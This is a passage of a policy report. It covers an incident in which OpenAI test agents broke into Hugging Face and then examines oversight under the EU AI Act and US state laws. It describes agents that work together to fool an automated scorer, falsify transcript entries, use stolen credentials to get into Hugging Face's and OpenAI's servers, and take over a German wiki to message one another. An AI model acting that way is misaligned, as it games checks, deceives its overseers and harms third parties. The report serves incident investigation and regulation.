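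The fullest account of what the agents did next is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent thought and did, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Hundreds of them divided up the work of finding a way to fool the scorer.

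On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. They copied private data and code, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

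When it first took responsibility, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR's explanation is better supported because it draws on the agents' messages and reasoning, which show that they could already produce the answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore have done little to stop the agents, which were worried about the marking. That worry was unfounded, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

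### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes in the software store since May. On 26 May an internal team noticed message-board activity and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the store and brought it down. Responders then found signs that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were using a new message board the next day.

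These were near misses, and OpenAI's staff knew about each of them. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages. Knight Capital had a similar problem with its 97 emails.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its training and testing. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what it had missed.

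### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible. But it did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether the model was commercial or open-weight. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

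Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruders did more clearly than where they came from, because the agents had used real users' credentials and sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. OpenAI's transcripts identified both the agents and their target, but OpenAI did not yet know it had a reason to search them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
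| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

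The credentials linked the agents to the break-in. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It also said its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored the files. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name, which might have led it to OpenAI sooner.

The alert on 19 July was about agents that had begun breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. Responders found the stored credentials while dealing with that break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what they had done.

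Hugging Face and OpenAI had no shared code like those that link orders to trades on European exchanges, but the stolen credentials happened to provide the same kind of link. A protocol for tracing agents to their operators would have to work even when an agent uses someone else's credentials, as these agents did.

OpenAI also had a security team, and it came forward within about a day of finding the evidence. Someone running an open-weight model at home might not have discovered the attack or reported it.

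### What the transcripts could prove

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, including its unedited reasoning. They needed both because they could not explain the attack from any single transcript. An agent that broke into a server might have been following an assignment from a second agent and using credentials that a third had posted. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the same coordinating agent. The investigators reconstructed these chains by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

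The investigators could also use the messages on the agents' message board to check whether transcripts were missing. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

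Most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, so the investigators estimated they had records of only a little over 90% of the activity. Some gaps arose when an agent's working environment reset and wiped the latest entries. An unknown share of the transcripts ended early. Agents also communicated in a few places outside the main board, although METR believes these carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

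The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them. The investigators estimated the times themselves and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates are accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but may not be accurate enough to show which of two agents acted first.

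Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were all small tests that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler falsification that it missed. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the record METR received.

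An agent's transcript should be harder to falsify than a ship's oil record book, because the developer's software produces it automatically. But these agents wanted to pass the test and thought their transcripts could make them fail, so they had a motive to interfere with the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in doing so.

The agents discussed the falsification openly in their reasoning, which they apparently did not try to disguise. METR is not sure why, and investigators cannot rely on future agents to be as open. Records that someone else holds are a useful safeguard. For instance, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time.

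### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not have read all this material. Many transcripts were longer than two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, one transcript of that length would take 100 hours to read, and 1,300 of that length would take one person 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using computing credits worth about $400,000 that OpenAI provided for free.

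These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. They produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst that summarised this did not make clear that the proposal was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had perhaps been too critical, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

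METR did not catch an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would be an obvious check. Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, because its requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards on commercial models blocked them. METR had trouble with similar safeguards until OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without them. An investigator who relies on a commercial model may therefore need its developer's cooperation, even when investigating that developer.

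METR's broad account is probably right despite these problems, because thousands of messages support it and the investigators checked many of them against transcripts. Its percentages and stories about individual agents are less certain.

### The terms of the inquiry

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment apart from free computing credits. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

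METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the order of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The inquiry did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack.

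OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed METR to quote thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling the model was a sensible way to prevent another attack, but it also kept the investigators from testing how the model behaved.

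Even so, OpenAI gave outsiders unusually early and open access. It let them in while its own investigation was still under way and invited them back twice to fix shortcomings they had identified. They received unredacted transcripts and questioned nine researchers. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, and it produced information that OpenAI's report lacks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR did not reproduce it either, but reported that agents were clearly told to use only the intended weakness.

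The main criticism is that the company under investigation set the limits. An aviation investigator does not need an airline's invitation, but OpenAI chose the dates, controlled the data and could decide whether to invite the same people again. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that this kind of dependence influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, because it did not want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents.

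The criticism applies more to the inquiry's omissions than to its findings. METR could test much of its evidence about the agents' behaviour that week, but it had no chance to examine why OpenAI let testing continue after the June alert, or whether the changes OpenAI has promised would work.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Shortly before its inquiry at OpenAI began, METR proposed deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan. AI companies would systematically log incidents in which agents acted against the intentions of their users or developers, and study the worst in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these studies, or at least review them thoroughly.

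METR already had evidence that such behaviour was not confined to one company. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents. In some, agents escaped their test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. The total does not show how common such behaviour is, just as a count of robotaxi crashes without the mileage does not give a crash rate.

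METR wants the deeper studies to establish what an agent was trying to achieve and how its training and circumstances led to that. Investigators cannot infer either from a harmful action alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a model may do something bad for benign reasons, and that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

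Impossible tasks were clearly part of the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, but training may have been too. OpenAI says that during training one agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the answer and earned a reward for it. OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one of the training runs behind the main model. These findings matter because every agent running on a model shares its training, as every 737 MAX shared the same flawed software. METR and Redwood did not check the findings because training was outside their inquiry.

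The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of METR's proposal:

| What METR's proposal asks for | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since training was out of scope |
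| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For the most thorough studies, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic's experience shows why investigators need to run the model. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, because they said so in their reasoning. Anthropic's researchers later edited the evidence in the transcript of one of them, Claude Mythos 5, and reran the model from various points. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, although unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.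 METR's account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face also relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and METR could not run this kind of test on the main model.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate these incidents on broader terms. METR will have eight weeks, or longer if both agree, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth in a set that the search had missed.

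Wider access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, but had cut nothing. Anthropic did make cuts a few weeks later, to METR's study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

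## The EU AI Act: database, logs and powers to inspect and withdraw

METR could examine OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI agreed. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, lets public authorities demand access whether or not a company agrees. It also provides for a database of AI systems, automatic logs and compulsory incident reports. But many of these rules do not apply yet, and they fit some AI agents much better than others.

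### Two sets of rules for one agent

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. GPT-5.6 Sol is a model, while a product that adds an interface and tools to it is a system. An agent usually falls under both sets of rules, because it is a system with a general-purpose model inside. The company that puts a model or system on the market is its "provider". An organisation that uses a system is its "deployer", which for an agent means the operator. People who use an agent privately, such as the television owner whose agent asks for a refund, have no duties as deployers.

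Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended use is in one of eight areas, including hiring, education and the administration of justice.

Intended use is hard to establish for an agent that will attempt almost anything. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study, from before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would settle some of the doubt. A general-purpose agent would count as high-risk unless its provider ruled out high-risk uses in all its materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed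 that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the model for. All providers must document their models, and providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models. It also supervises agents whose provider made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's Dots. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products are safe, supervise most other agents.

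### What applies today

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the eight areas and by 12 months for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
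| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| AI Office's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties in the eight areas, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

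The Act's high-risk rules therefore do not yet apply to an employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants, although discrimination and data protection law do. Even after December 2027, an agent already on the market by then will generally stay exempt until its design changes significantly. Software companies update their products often, so this exemption may not last long for most agents.

### What the database would hold

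Suppose in 2028 a software company in Dublin sells a new hiring agent that runs on another developer's model. A retailer in Lyon uses it, and the retailer's staff approve the agent's rejections without reading them. The agent marks down anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and most of these applicants are women who stopped work to raise children.

Article 49 requires the software company to register itself and the agent before selling it. The entry goes into an EU database, which is public under Article 71 except for restricted sections covering fields such as policing. The entry lists the company's contact details, the agent's name and purpose, and the countries where it is on sale.

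Only public bodies must register their use of a system, so the retailer does not have to. It must tell applicants that it is using the agent, and they can then look up who made it. But a regulator that finds a fault in the agent cannot use the database to find every private employer that uses it, and has to ask the software company for its customer list.

One entry covers every copy of the agent, much as one type certificate covers every aircraft of the same design. The database would not link a particular rejection email to the agent that sent it. This matters little here because the applicants know which retailer rejected them, but it would be a serious gap if an agent probed a stranger's computer.

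The Digital Omnibus left this registration duty in place. Providers must also register any decision that a system is not high-risk even though its use falls within one of the eight areas, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. The Commission proposed dropping this second requirement in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council both wanted to keep it, and it appears to have survived. It is worth having, because regulators would otherwise find it very hard to identify a provider that wrongly exempts itself.

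### What the logs would show

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, so the provider of a hiring agent has to decide what to log. A log of only each applicant's score would be much less useful than one that also held the application, the agent's reasons and the version of the model.

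No single entry would reveal the fault, since employers reject people all the time. An investigator would have to compare groups:

| Applicants | Number | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year out of work | 750 | 600 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 2,250 | 900 | 40% |

If the agent had treated both groups alike, it would have rejected about 300 of the 750, so it probably rejected another 300 because of the gap. To show that this discriminated against women, the investigator would also need to know the applicants' sex, which the log might not record.

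Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the agent began rejecting people in January and nobody complained until September, the retailer might already have deleted the earliest logs. Ship operators and trading firms have to keep their records for years. Privacy is a reason to delete job applications sooner, but six months is a short time to detect a fault that appears only in the statistics.

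The developer of the underlying model may hold a third set of records, which the software company might need to explain the agent's behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not require model providers to disclose enough for this purpose. Good records also may not exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, check it against what that person had authorised, and contest it afterwards.

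### Who must report, and by when

Article 73 requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The retailer's rejections would probably qualify because they discriminate against women. If the agent had instead rejected 300 people because it could not open their files, it would have harmed them just as much, but probably nobody would have had to report it.

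| Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Tell the software company, then the French authority | Immediately |
| Software company | Report to the French authority | Once a link to the agent is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident |
| French authority | Tell the bodies that protect fundamental rights | After receiving the report |
| French authority | Notify the Commission | Immediately |
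| French authority | Take appropriate measures | Within 7 days of the report |

If the retailer cannot reach the software company, it takes over the company's reporting duties. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the company counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to the law firm Freshfields. The 15-day reporting deadline drops to 10 days after a death, and to 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several countries. A hiring agent sold throughout the EU could cause such an infringement.

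All these deadlines start only when somebody notices the problem. The retailer's staff did not read the rejections, so they would probably learn of it from an applicant. Rejected applicants can ask the retailer to explain the agent's part in the decision, and anyone can complain to the authority, but a single applicant cannot see the 80% figure.

The software company must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before changing the agent in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no specific rule requires the company to report its findings. The authority can demand the relevant documents, which makes the gap less serious, but it has to think to ask for them. The authority must also decide on its first measures within a week, when the company may not yet know what went wrong. A company could keep quiet about what it had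 found, as Cruise did about the dragging.

### Inspecting the agent and stopping it

Under Article 74, the French authority can get full access to the company's documentation and to the data used to train and test the agent. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has already tried testing and other checks, or found them insufficient. These conditions make access to code more limited than under the American proposal to let the CFTC read trading firms' code without a subpoena. EU product safety law also lets the authority enter business premises, inspect them without notice and take product samples apart.

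Source code would probably reveal little about how the hiring agent judges applicants, because its judgement comes mostly from the model. A better test would be to give the agent pairs of invented applications that are identical except that one shows a year out of work. An inspector could do this in an afternoon without access to any of the company's secrets.

If the authority finds that the agent breaks the rules, it must order the company under Article 79 to correct, withdraw or recall the agent within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops further sales, while recall takes the agent out of use where customers already have it. Only a correction or a recall would help the people applying to the retailer. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the agent in France, and the ban can extend to the rest of the EU unless another member country or the Commission objects within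 three months.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the authority can also, in some circumstances, ask other companies to cut off the interface through which customers reach a system. This would immediately stop an agent that runs on a rented model.

The retailer could act sooner than anyone else. Article 26 requires it to suspend use of the agent if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk. But suspending the agent would not get the applicants interviews. The Act gives them no right to sue, so they would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

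### Incident reports about models

The developer of the model inside the hiring agent already has its own duties. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. By mid-2026, 24 model providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused.

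The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must also send the AI Office an analysis of the causes, which the software company in Dublin would not have to do. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is weaker than the protection EU law gives pilots, because it does not rule out a fine.

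In a separate incident from the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. The company then filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it had received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

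A report in May or June about the earlier message boards inside OpenAI could have been more useful than any report in July.

### The power to evaluate and restrict a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lists the access the Commission can demand. This can include:

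- the model's source code and trained parameters
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model

The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous twelve months. METR had much less access at OpenAI than the Commission can require.

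After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. These powers would not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

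Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A company can be fined for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if its model complies with the rules. Under a similar rule, Cruise could have been fined far more than it was for its incomplete crash reports.

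The power to compel access is probably very useful. While the AI Office could still only request access, the EU spent months seeking it for Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed to share the model in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

### What followed OpenAI's notice

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before going public, and that Anthropic did the same with its own incidents. OpenAI went public within about a day of finding the evidence, so it seems to have easily met the code's five-day deadline, if the deadline applied. On 31 July Commission officials were still deciding whether to follow up formally.

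The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

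In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether these were among the August requests. Virkkunen said the AI Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By early December, neither company was publicly known to have been fined or ordered to change anything.

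The Commission may not have authority over the break-in. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model.

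The case for the exemption is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because if that model was already on the market, OpenAI was not testing it before release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version without the usual safeguards, which it does not offer to the public. The Commission could also argue that the Act already covers some unreleased models, since a provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold. But that rule requires only notice, so it gives little support for a duty to contain the model.

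If the lawyers are right, the AI Office cannot use its strongest powers, such as demanding a model's parameters, on an unreleased model, even one that has just broken into another company. Even if the Act does apply, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out.

### Too many hands and too few inspectors

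Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's main weakness with agents is its focus on separate products, each with a known purpose and provider. An agent's risks also depend on the tools, accounts and permissions its operator gives it, which can change after the provider has finished its checks. When something goes wrong, the model's developer, the software company and the operator may each be able to explain only part of it. Agents from several companies can also cause harm together, and it may then be hard to show that any one of them caused the incident and so has to be reported.

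They also find a mismatch in the rules on human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it and stop it in a safe state. The deployer must assign competent people and follow the instructions, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to set up complex controls that the provider recommends. This omission is serious because the retailer in Lyon is the only party that sees the agent at work every day. Stopping an agent safely is also hard if it has already sent the emails or moved the money.

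Their criticism of the Commission's discretion over models is less persuasive. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, the national authority must act, whereas the Commission may choose whether to act against a model. But thousands of businesses may depend on one model, and an order to withdraw it would stop all their products at once. Some discretion seems sensible, as long as the Commission has enough people to use it well.

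That is doubtful at present. The unit with the new powers over models had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. The experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. The AI Office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, which would help, but it would compete for the same few people.

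It also has no clear source of computing power for large evaluations. METR relied on computing credits from OpenAI for its analysis of the Hugging Face break-in.

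## California, New York and Illinois: registration and incident reporting for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish their safety plans and report the worst incidents. None of the three laws lets an official examine a model or stop it, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand a model's trained parameters and order the model off the market.

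### One template in three states

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The governor had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, the year before, and a California State Assembly committee described the new one as "very light-touch". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed the same template in SB 315. Its governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

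All three laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The table compares the other provisions of the three texts, as they appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety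 Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
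| Public access to incident reports | None | None | None |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 2028 |
| Inspection by officials | None | None | None |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### New York's register of companies

On 10 November 2026, New York opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). DIGIT, a new office within the state's financial regulator, runs the portal. The state's announcement did not name any company that had registered.

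The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to file its names and addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner.

New York will therefore register OpenAI but not its agents. The law does not require the filing to list models either, although a company must renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. When Hugging Face found unknown agents in its systems, it could not have worked out which company to call from a list of companies. The contact details might save an official some time once somebody has linked the agents to a company, but they do not appear on the public list. DIGIT can decide what else the form must contain and make further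 rules, so it could probably ask for a list of models without a new law.

No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. Registration resembles a licence in that respect, but the law does not say that DIGIT can refuse or revoke a filing, as California's DMV could with Cruise's permits. The specific penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

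### Was the break-in a "critical safety incident"?

The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
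- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

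The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack by agents that had evaded OpenAI's control, which is the kind of conduct the law covers. But it injured nobody, and nothing suggests it caused close to $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to fool an automated scorer and falsified entries in some of their transcripts. The clause excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not false records. OpenAI would have had a better defence in the final condition, which requires the deception to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That is hard to argue here because the falsifications that METR found were small and easy to spot.

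California officials decided that the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The news site says the law covers only certain incidents that occur outside evaluations, such as injuries, deaths and dangerously deceptive behaviour. In the law itself, however, only the clause on deception exempts evaluations. The other clauses did not cover the hack because it caused too little harm.

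New York's and Illinois's laws would not have required anyone to report it either, even if they had been in force in July, because they define an incident in the same words. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet that definition.

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in 2025 might well have covered the break-in. As Counsel Stack reproduces it, that text counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident, along with the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company seems to meet that definition. The earlier warnings inside OpenAI might have met it too, because agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May.

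But an agent that emails the wrong customer is also doing something its user did not ask for. Under the old wording, a developer would have had to decide, case by case, whether each such mistake was evidence of a greater risk.

### Secret reports

A developer's first report can be very short. It must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a plain description. The states also ask on their forms whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may add to the report later but does not have to, so the state might never learn the cause. The EU's code of practice requires an analysis of the causes.

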